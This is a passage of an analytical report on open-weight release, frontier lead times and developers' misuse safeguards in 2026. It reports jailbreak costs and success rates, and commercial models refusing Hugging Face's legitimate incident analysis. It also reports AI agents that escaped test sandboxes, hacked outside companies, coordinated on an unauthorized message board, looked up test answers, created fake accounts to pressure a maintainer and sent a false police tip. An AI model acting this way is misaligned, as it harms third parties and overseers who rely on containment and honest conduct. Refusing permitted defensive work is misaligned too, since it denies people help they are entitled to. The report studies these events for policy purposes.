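Defenders sometimes need that independence in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions. Commey recounts that the models refused because the records contained real attack commands, which the safeguards treated as signs of an attack. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers, which also kept sensitive evidence inside the company. This is one incident, and nobody has published how often such refusals happen. Commey suggests that providers could also offer an emergency mode for identified responders, or that organizations could keep a vetted model on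 their own machines without anyone publishing its weights.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026), two computer scientists writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, object to what governments would have to do to keep dangerous models out of circulation. They call a government action extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm occurs, places the burden on toolmakers instead of criminals, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They think restricting models can gain a few months at most. Like Toner, they expect that a government that wanted more time would need increasingly intrusive controls, such as licenses for developers, bans on some open weights, and limits even on paid services. They regard the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as an early example of such control.

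Kapoor and Narayanan draw their precedents mostly from computing. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid most of those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Automated tools have long been better than people at finding software flaws, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had better access to the systems being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such changes caused some harm, since teenagers could once bring down major websites. They also accept that restricting the most advanced models may help in the short run.

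These precedents are reassuring about software, where defenders can use the same tools as attackers to find flaws and then fix them, but there is no similarly quick way to protect a population vulnerable to a biological attack. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker must still obtain materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can obstruct each step. They favor much the same measures as Toner. But those measures also take time to put in place, which is a reason to delay publication until they are working.

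### Why publication is hard to correct

The most important reply to advocates of open weights is that nobody can recall weights once they are published, whereas a developer that withholds a model unnecessarily can still release it later. This favors waiting when it is unclear whether a model is dangerous.

Waiting can also do permanent harm, because releasing a withheld model later can't undo deaths from an attack it would have helped to prevent. Commey notes that controlled access can also fail irreversibly, through theft from the provider or a political takeover of it, though his starting assumptions assign no irreversible harm to controlled access and substantial irreversible harm to open weights.

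Publishing weights also does less for small defenders than its advocates sometimes suggest. Moonshot recommended at least 64 specialized processors to run Kimi K3, which it published in July 2026, so most hospitals could download the model but not run it. In Mozilla's survey of developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, a gap that Mozilla attributes to poor tools rather than to the models' abilities. When Commey added deployment delays to his starting assumptions, publishing immediately with safeguards beat giving defenders early access only if defenders could put the model to work sooner than sophisticated attackers.

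A leader could address some of the concern about its power without publishing anything. It could give several independent institutions working copies of its best model, as Forethought recommends, and let hospitals and software maintainers use it through organizations they already trust. Each additional copy would make it harder for the leader to abuse an exclusive capability, but would also give thieves another place to steal the model from.

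## How long a lead lasts

The easiest way for attackers to avoid a careful leader's safeguards is usually to download an open-weight model instead, so most attempts to measure how long the lead delays attackers compare open-weight models with older closed ones. In 2026, independent estimates of the lag ranged from about two months to about eight.

Four testers produced most of these estimates. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the hacking tests described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in several fields, then did the same for a model from the Beijing company Z.ai in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *Open-weight models* collects estimates from the research group Epoch AI, including the one for cyber skills by Barry and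 a colleague. Raschka used general scores from Artificial Analysis.

| Tester | Abilities compared | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber skills | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
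| CAISI | Overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber skills | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall | Best available, January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | Overall | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |

### Short tasks and long attacks

AISI's 70 short tasks each test a particular skill, such as breaking a code or attacking a website. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest suit experts with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February at all four levels of difficulty.

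The institute's longer test, called The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when new.

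A serious attack looks more like the long test than the short tasks, so the longer lag is probably the better guide to how much time defenders have. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, takes the result as a sign that open models can look strong but generalize less well than closed ones. Anthropic sells closed models, so Clark has an interest in that conclusion. AISI treats the long test as weaker evidence because there are fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell from the long test whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

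AISI found that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. But GLM-5.2 had caught up only with closed models from before April 2026. That month, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps as quickly.

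Tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 gave an early indication in July of how far it trailed the leading American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could write exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in, for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The most severe kind of exploit lets an attacker run any code on the target. The leading American models wrote one for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 wrote none. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

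On Raschka's general measure, the same model was only 95 days behind when its weights were released. So a model can be about three months behind overall and still lack one of the most dangerous skills entirely.

Averages can also make a follower look safer than it is. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. However, failed attempts against a real company might alert its defenders, whereas The Last Ones has no defenders. Followers may succeed occasionally months before they succeed reliably, and which of the two matters depends on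 how many tries an attacker gets.

### Why one model can be two or eight months behind

The estimated size of a lead can depend heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek selected for its own report, but CAISI put it eight months behind.

CAISI borrowed a method from the people who design school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, then finds the values that best fit all the results. The chance that a model solves a task is

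1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a better chance of solving easier ones. CAISI fitted the formula to 35 models and 16 sets of tests, giving equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It expressed ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, while GPT-5.5, which came out a day earlier, scored 1,260. That difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

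Most of the gap came from tests that developers were less able to prepare for. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a software engineering test that CAISI kept private, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers can tune a model to do well on tests they have seen, and Epoch AI says open-weight developers plausibly do more of this than closed ones. CAISI also committed to its tests before seeing the results, which makes its estimate more trustworthy than DeepSeek's.

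The measured lag also depends on how catching up is defined. For every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. This gave an average lag of four months. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average rose to six months.

Kimi K2.6 shows how the two rules differ. It came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index, above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). It had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro under the strict rule, but it might have under the lenient rule, because the margins of error overlap. Someone deciding when to expect a dangerous open model should probably prefer the lenient rule, since relying on a difference that might not exist would be rash.

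Raschka takes each score at face value. When a developer publishes a model's weights, Raschka counts the days since a public closed model first scored as high or higher. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the count on November 4 was 64 days, which is how long people who rely on downloads had to wait for that level of ability. By December 3 it had grown to 93 days because no better open model had arrived, and this was the age of the best ability they could download at that point.

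His method can date only the levels that open models have already reached. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 had a score of 368 on the scale he used, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337. Nobody could yet know how long Fable 5.2 would stay ahead of every open model.

A lag of the same number of months is also a larger gap in ability when AI is improving faster. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind the closed frontier, and at least four. He thought the lag had shrunk in months, but that "the months are denser now". A three-month lag during rapid progress may leave a follower further behind than a six-month lag did during slower progress. For misuse, though, when a follower crosses the dangerous threshold matters more than how far ahead the leader is by then, unless the leader's newer models can help defenders.

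Comparisons between countries give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. These figures include closed Chinese models and leave out open American ones, so they do not measure how long attackers must wait for a comparable model they can download.

### Leads in unreleased models

All these estimates use public release dates, but a developer has a capability as soon as it finishes training the model. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, while a follower finishes an equally capable one in May and publishes its weights in July. The releases are three months apart, but the developers reached the capability four months apart. Attackers who needed downloadable weights had to wait until July, six months after the leader first had the capability, so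 defenders had at most six months to prepare.

Withholding models also makes the measured lag look shorter. If a leader keeps its best model private, open models are compared with a weaker public closed model, so followers appear closer than they are. Epoch AI says its four-month estimate may be too low partly because leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. A shrinking public lag could therefore mean that followers are catching up or that leaders are releasing less.

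Followers have private models too. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 to customers on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai planned to publish that model two weeks after announcing it. These delays are short, but outsiders do not know how long either company had its model before announcing it. A government with influence over a follower might get access before the public.

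### The missing measurement for biology

No tester has published an estimate of the lag in biological capabilities comparable to those for hacking. The closest is from the nonprofit SaferAI, which put GLM-5.2 a few months behind on both cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A single estimate for one model cannot show whether the gap is shrinking or whether the tasks test skills that would help someone make a weapon.

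Governments have tested the biological abilities of frontier models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could outperform people with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and diagnosing failed experiments. But its estimate that open-weight models lag by four to eight months came from outside data on general ability. CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2's safeguards would stop it from answering sensitive biology questions, but did not check whether its answers were accurate.

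CAISI's general science tests include some biology, and the gaps on them are small. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on the public graduate-level questions, against 93% for Mythos Preview. On a harder set, which also covers physics and chemistry, they scored about 75% and 83%. Open models therefore seem close behind in scientific knowledge, but these scores are little evidence of whether a model can guide a beginner through months of laboratory work. If biology follows the same pattern as hacking, the lag will be longer for that kind of help than for answering questions, but nobody has tested this.

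To measure the lag properly, testers would have to give the same biological tasks to successive open and closed models, with safeguards disabled, over several years. They would also need trials in which beginners do real laboratory work with and without each model, because a good score on a written test does not establish uplift. Such trials are slow, as Anthropic found, and if one takes longer than the lag, followers will have matched the tested models before the results are available. Testers may also want to keep their most realistic tasks secret, which would make it hard for others to compare results.

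Until someone does this work, any forecast for biology based on a cyber lag is a guess. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking tests.

### Cheaper training

Followers catch up partly because the cost of reaching any given capability falls. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown write a model's performance as

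p = f(i)

where i is the money spent on computing for training and f is how efficiently developers turn money into performance. Better chips and better training methods both raise f over time. In 2017, training a program to identify the objects in photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5.

Pilz and colleagues use the term "access effect" for the falling cost of a given level of performance. Their "performance effect" is that a given budget buys more performance each year, which helps the biggest spender stay ahead.

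A follower's lag can be roughly estimated from its budget. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and that better methods halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost of reaching a given capability by a factor of about 3.6 a year. If budgets stay constant, a follower with 1/R of the leader's budget would reach the same capability log(R)/log(3.6) years after the leader. That is about six and a half months for a follower with half the leader's budget and about 22 months for one with a tenth.

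Real followers have moved faster than this. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's general index, against GPT-5's 150.0. At the rate seen in image recognition, improvements in methods alone would have taken more than two and a half years to make up that difference in computing power.

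Part of the explanation may be that methods for training language models improve faster than those for image recognition did. Followers also know which approaches worked and can save money by not repeating the leader's failures. Leading companies publish much less about their methods than they did in 2019, but Pilz and colleagues note that ideas still spread when employees change jobs or another team makes the same discovery.

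A follower can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by extending the later stages of GLM-5.2's training, and Interconnects reports that the result beat Claude Fable 5 on some tests. A rule or forecast that counts only large new training runs would miss this kind of advance.

The leader's advantage shrinks if a task has a ceiling on performance. Once a program reads handwriting with more than 99% accuracy, a larger budget can hardly improve it, and followers catch up. Some kinds of misuse may have a similar ceiling. If a model can already guide an attacker through every step of an attack, a better model adds little danger. The access effect then determines when attackers have all the help they need, and the leader's further progress matters only if it improves defences.

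### Distillation and theft

Distillation lets a follower benefit directly from the leader's spending. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, so many of the accounts may have looked like ordinary customers.

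This is an accusation by a competitor, and it does not show how many months distillation saved. Mowshowitz judged Kimi K3 to be only "somewhat distilled". The effect could become clearer if American companies stop the distillation. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that the Chinese lag might grow to as much as nine months as developers faced a crackdown on distillation and limits on access to chips.

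Distillation may copy dangerous skills less well than ordinary ones. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor results at writing exploits. A follower using distillation can train only on answers that the leader's model gives, so safeguards that block exploits may also keep them out of the follower's training data. If so, the leader's safeguards affect how soon a follower's model becomes dangerous, as well as what the leader's own customers can do. The follower could still teach its model the same skills in other ways, such as letting it practise on software with known flaws.

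Withholding a model prevents distillation but not theft. Someone who steals the weights gets all of the model's capabilities at once, including any dangerous ones that its safeguards blocked, without paying for training. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, governments and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. The lag then depends on how long the leader can keep its weights secure, not on the size of its technical lead.

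Lag estimates measure how long the public waits for a capability. A state that secretly stole a model may not have waited at all, and they would not show this. The estimates are most useful for judging the danger from people who could not steal a model themselves and would not be given one by a government that had stolen it.

### Who meets a new danger first

The developers that spend the most usually reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, so Pilz and colleagues particularly want them to test their models thoroughly and share what they find. But if the leading developer tests poorly, its customers may discover a dangerous capability before it does, and some of them may be attackers.

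Biology may also be an exception to the rule that the biggest spender develops a capability first. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. Pilz and colleagues warn that such specialized tools could help someone develop biological weapons. A university or small company could build one while the leading AI companies were looking for the same danger in their general models.

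Among those leading companies, the order can change within weeks. On Epoch AI's general index, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 edged past Google's Gemini 3 Pro 23 days after the Google model's release, and GPT-5.4 Pro passed Gemini 3.1 Pro after 14 days, though both differences were smaller than the margins of error. The lags of several months separate these companies as a group from the developers of open-weight models. Any one of the companies may be the first to cross the next dangerous threshold. If the others follow within weeks, the first company's precautions can delay misuse by only those weeks unless the others take precautions too.

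## How far developers differ in preventing misuse

In 2026, testers found large differences in how well the leading companies guarded their models. Without such differences, it would hardly matter which company crossed the next dangerous threshold first. But many published tests compare closed American models with open-weight Chinese ones, so it is hard to tell how much of the differences comes from the company and how much from publishing the weights.

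### Closed models

The fairest comparison is between four American models whose developers all keep the weights private. In July 2026, FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one, meaning to bypass its safeguards and get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be reliably jailbroken for under $300.

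Open weights cannot explain this gap, so it must come from the companies or the particular models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was several months older than Fable 5, and Google may have improved its safeguards since. A model that withstood FAR.AI's attacks might fail against better ones. But $300 would not deter anyone planning a mass killing, and the companies with weaker safeguards could have improved them without new research. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard consists entirely of defences that other developers already use.

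An attacker can use Grok or Gemini, which are easier to misuse, instead of Fable 5. Fable 5's safeguards therefore protect the public only from harms that Fable 5 could help an attacker cause and those models could not.

Later tests also found differences between closed models. The security company Gray Swan publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For attempts to get help with chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released the same week. For biological weapons, it was 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon.

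If each attempt has a chance p of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attacker would need about 12 attempts for an even chance of getting chemical weapons help from Gemini 4 Neon, and about 50 from GPT-6.2 Astra. A patient person could make that many attempts on either model if nobody was monitoring the account. A company that closes an account after a few suspicious requests could therefore do more to prevent misuse than one whose model fails less often but who does not monitor accounts. Gray Swan's percentages do not measure the effect of monitoring.

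### Open-weight models

CAISI put sensitive biology questions to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, other Chinese open-weight models and closed American models. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models, and in more detail, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 30 requests for hacking help with an openly malicious or unauthorized purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. That jailbreak also tended to make the model's answers less detailed. But the model refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to write working exploits without stating a bad purpose. A company testing its own software might make the same request, so a developer that blocked all such work would also block defenders.

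DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, did much worse in earlier tests. One of its models refused none of CAISI's requests for help with hacking and online scams, while similar American models refused almost all of them, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. The article argues for weakening China's AI developers, so it is not a neutral source. It also points out that the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of only American systems until 2026. Outsiders therefore know less about how Chinese developers' safeguards have changed over time.

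When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack simulated networks. The testers switched off the American models' filters to measure their full capabilities, so the results cannot show whose safeguards are stronger. The results can also mislead readers about which model would help an attacker most. The best American models completed the simulated attack far more often than Kimi K3 did, but ordinary customers do not get the unfiltered versions. A criminal may therefore get more help from a less capable model that attempts the task than from a more capable one that refuses.

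These tests can also come too late to affect a release. CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights, and released its assessment on July 17. The Kimi K3 results came out four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights.

### Company or form of release

CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with whatever filters their developers had added. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without extra filters, as an attacker could. It did not test the services that Z.ai and DeepSeek run themselves, and warned that the results there might differ. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a ranking of models by how well they refuse harmful requests, uses the same approach. This is a sensible way to measure the danger from each model, but it is a poor way to judge how careful a developer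 is, because a company may have built good filters for its own service and still score badly if it also offers the model for download without them.

Comparing companies that release their models in the same way gives a better idea of how much the company matters.

| Comparison | Form of release | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (FAR.AI) | All closed | Two held, two failed for under $300 each |
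| GLM-5.2 with other Chinese models (CAISI) | All open weights | GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions |
| GLM-5.2 with American models (CAISI) | Open weights with closed | GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions |

The first two comparisons suggest that developers differ even when they release models in the same way. The third mixes the effects of the developer and the release method. To separate them, testers could put the same questions to one model, once through its developer's own service and once as a download. Any difference in the answers would come from the filters that the download lacks.

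Refusals also offer less protection when a model's weights are public, because users can remove its safeguards. CAISI's results therefore show only how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts alone. GLM-5.2's stronger refusals may stop a casual user but would do little against a group with some technical skill. The risk from such a group depends on the model's capabilities, which a developer that publishes weights can limit only before release.

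### What Moonshot took out

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking skills of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October 2026 the company announced that it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, including simulated practice environments, while keeping general coding skills. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the released version solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

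Leaving hacking out of the additional training doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but reduced the improvement from that training by only about a sixth. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with far more training, so the omission would not necessarily erase the hacking ability that Kimi K3 already had. Moonshot was also trying to make the model good at programming, a skill that tends to help with hacking.

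The cut may matter more in a long attack. Suppose an attacker must exploit five flaws in a row, gets one try at each, and succeeds at the rates in Moonshot's test. The attacker would complete the attack 61% of the time with the uncut version, 35% with the released version and 0.4% with Kimi K3. An attacker who could retry each step would lose much less from the cut. Someone with the weights and enough computing power might also train the missing skills back in, and the uncut version shows that the same model could learn them.

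Moonshot's stated aim was modest. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) quotes the company as not wanting to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot is comparing its model with the best available anywhere, including closed models that most attackers can use only through filters. So each time Anthropic or OpenAI advances the frontier, Moonshot can release a more dangerous model and still meet its aim.

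A stricter rule would compare each release with the models people can already download. K3.1 Pro may have met that rule too, since Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. If so, publishing K3.1 Pro gave attackers little they could not already get.

All these figures come from Moonshot itself. Its motives are also uncertain, because China had proposed restricting exports of some AI hacking tools the week before, and the White House had accused the company in July of using banned chips. Still, Moonshot's July model would attempt cyberattacks on request, and the company gave up some of its October model's ability to carry them out. A judgement in the summer that Moonshot was careless would have been out of date by October.

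### One model, two levels of access

Anthropic varies its safeguards by customer. According to its November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic launched an earlier pair in June, in which Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

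This arrangement addresses the problem Hugging Face's staff had in July, when commercial models refused to help them investigate a break-in. A hospital's security team can get help that Anthropic would not give an anonymous customer. But the protection now depends on vetting as well as filters. An attacker might apply under a false identity, take a job at an approved organization or steal an employee's login. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 with the filters in place, so its result is not evidence about any of these risks.

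Open weights rule out such an arrangement. Moonshot had to choose one level of hacking ability for everyone who downloads K3.1 Pro, including hospitals and criminals. Anthropic can give the two groups different products and later change what either group gets.

The US government prompted some of the limits on access to AI models in 2026. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its June release, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government wanted to assess it. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. Outsiders therefore need to know who asked for a restriction before they count it in a company's favor.

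### Ratings of whole companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies rather than models. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence the institute gathered on 37 indicators. Each company's overall grade is the average of its six area grades. The table includes two of the areas. "Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous capabilities, and "current harms" includes scores on safety tests, the company's record of incidents and its military work.

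| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai | D | D− | F | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F | C− |
| xAI | D | F | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

The three failing companies are American, Chinese and French. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. The company also did not answer the institute's survey, for the first time since the first edition.

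An overall grade is a rough guide to how well a company prevents misuse, because the institute also counts things that have little to do with misuse, such as whether a company endorsed a statement against building superintelligence. Z.ai and Alibaba received better grades than Meta for current harms but failed on risk assessment, so their models may behave reasonably well today while the companies have little idea of what their next models could do. The index also leaves out Moonshot, whose K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model by December.

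Google DeepMind's average was 2.01 on a scale where an A is worth 4, far closer to OpenAI's 2.28 than to xAI's 0.65. Yet in FAR.AI's test, published the same month, the safeguards on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for under $300, as did those on xAI's model, despite Google's good policies and broad testing. The institute concludes that public statements by executives at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI are an unreliable guide to what their companies do. It adds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous.

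The largest gap in the ratings concerns the theft of model weights. The institute could not assess how much companies spend on protecting them because companies rarely disclose it. The public therefore has almost no basis for ranking developers on the risk from attackers who would steal a model instead of asking it for help.

### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, models from all four of the highest-rated companies entered outsiders' real computer systems during tests. These incidents are evidence of how well the companies contain dangerous systems and judge when a test is safe to run. They were not misuse, because nobody asked the models to attack those targets.

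OpenAI's incident was the largest. In August, the evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between July 30 and September 9. Testers had told the Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

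CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reported a similar case in August, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* reported another in September.

In October, Anthropic also reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction. It called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, in July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

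Anthropic was among the companies that had these failures, despite having the strongest reputation for care among them. The number of publicly known incidents is a poor basis for ranking the companies, though. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, so a company that looks hard for dangerous abilities runs risky experiments that a less thorough one avoids. A company that reports its failures also looks worse than one that keeps quiet. These accounts include no comparable case involving xAI or Mistral, but both companies received poor grades for testing and for sharing information.

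Outside testers have made similar mistakes. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) records that Kimi K3 got out of a British test environment through a configuration flaw. Constantin reports that the model was looking for the test's answers online. In a July test of Mythos 5, the UK's AI Security Institute left internet access on and cyber safeguards off, and the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute is among the world's most experienced testers of dangerous capabilities, so these accidents probably reflect how hard such models are to contain as well as how careful each company is.

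The companies wrongly believed they had isolated these models, which raises the worry that they may also be wrong about how well they have protected their weights. Someone who stole the weights could remove every safeguard against misuse that FAR.AI and Gray Swan tested. The weights may be much better protected than the test networks, but outsiders cannot check.

How a company responds to a failure may reveal more than the failure itself. Useful evidence would include how long the company took to notice, whether it told the victims promptly, whether it repeated the mistake, and who investigated. OpenAI's break-in received an independent but brief investigation. Anthropic itself made the finding that its models had not tried to conceal anything in the four break-ins.

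## What defenders can do with the lead time: biology, software and finance

Even a company that guards its models perfectly cannot stop others from matching them, so its caution prevents later attacks only if defenders use the lead time well. The best-documented lead of 2026 lasted just under seven months, from April 7, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public, to November 4, when Moonshot published the weights of a model with comparable skill at simulated cyberattacks. In seven months, a well-staffed company can fix hundreds of flaws in a web browser. Open-source maintainers, however, fixed only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Nobody has ever developed, tested and distributed a vaccine against a new disease in seven months.

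### Biology: design and laboratory work

The largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory found little benefit. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless type that researchers use in gene therapy. Half could search the internet but not use AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to order.

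Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few people succeeded that the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Partial progress is more informative. 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

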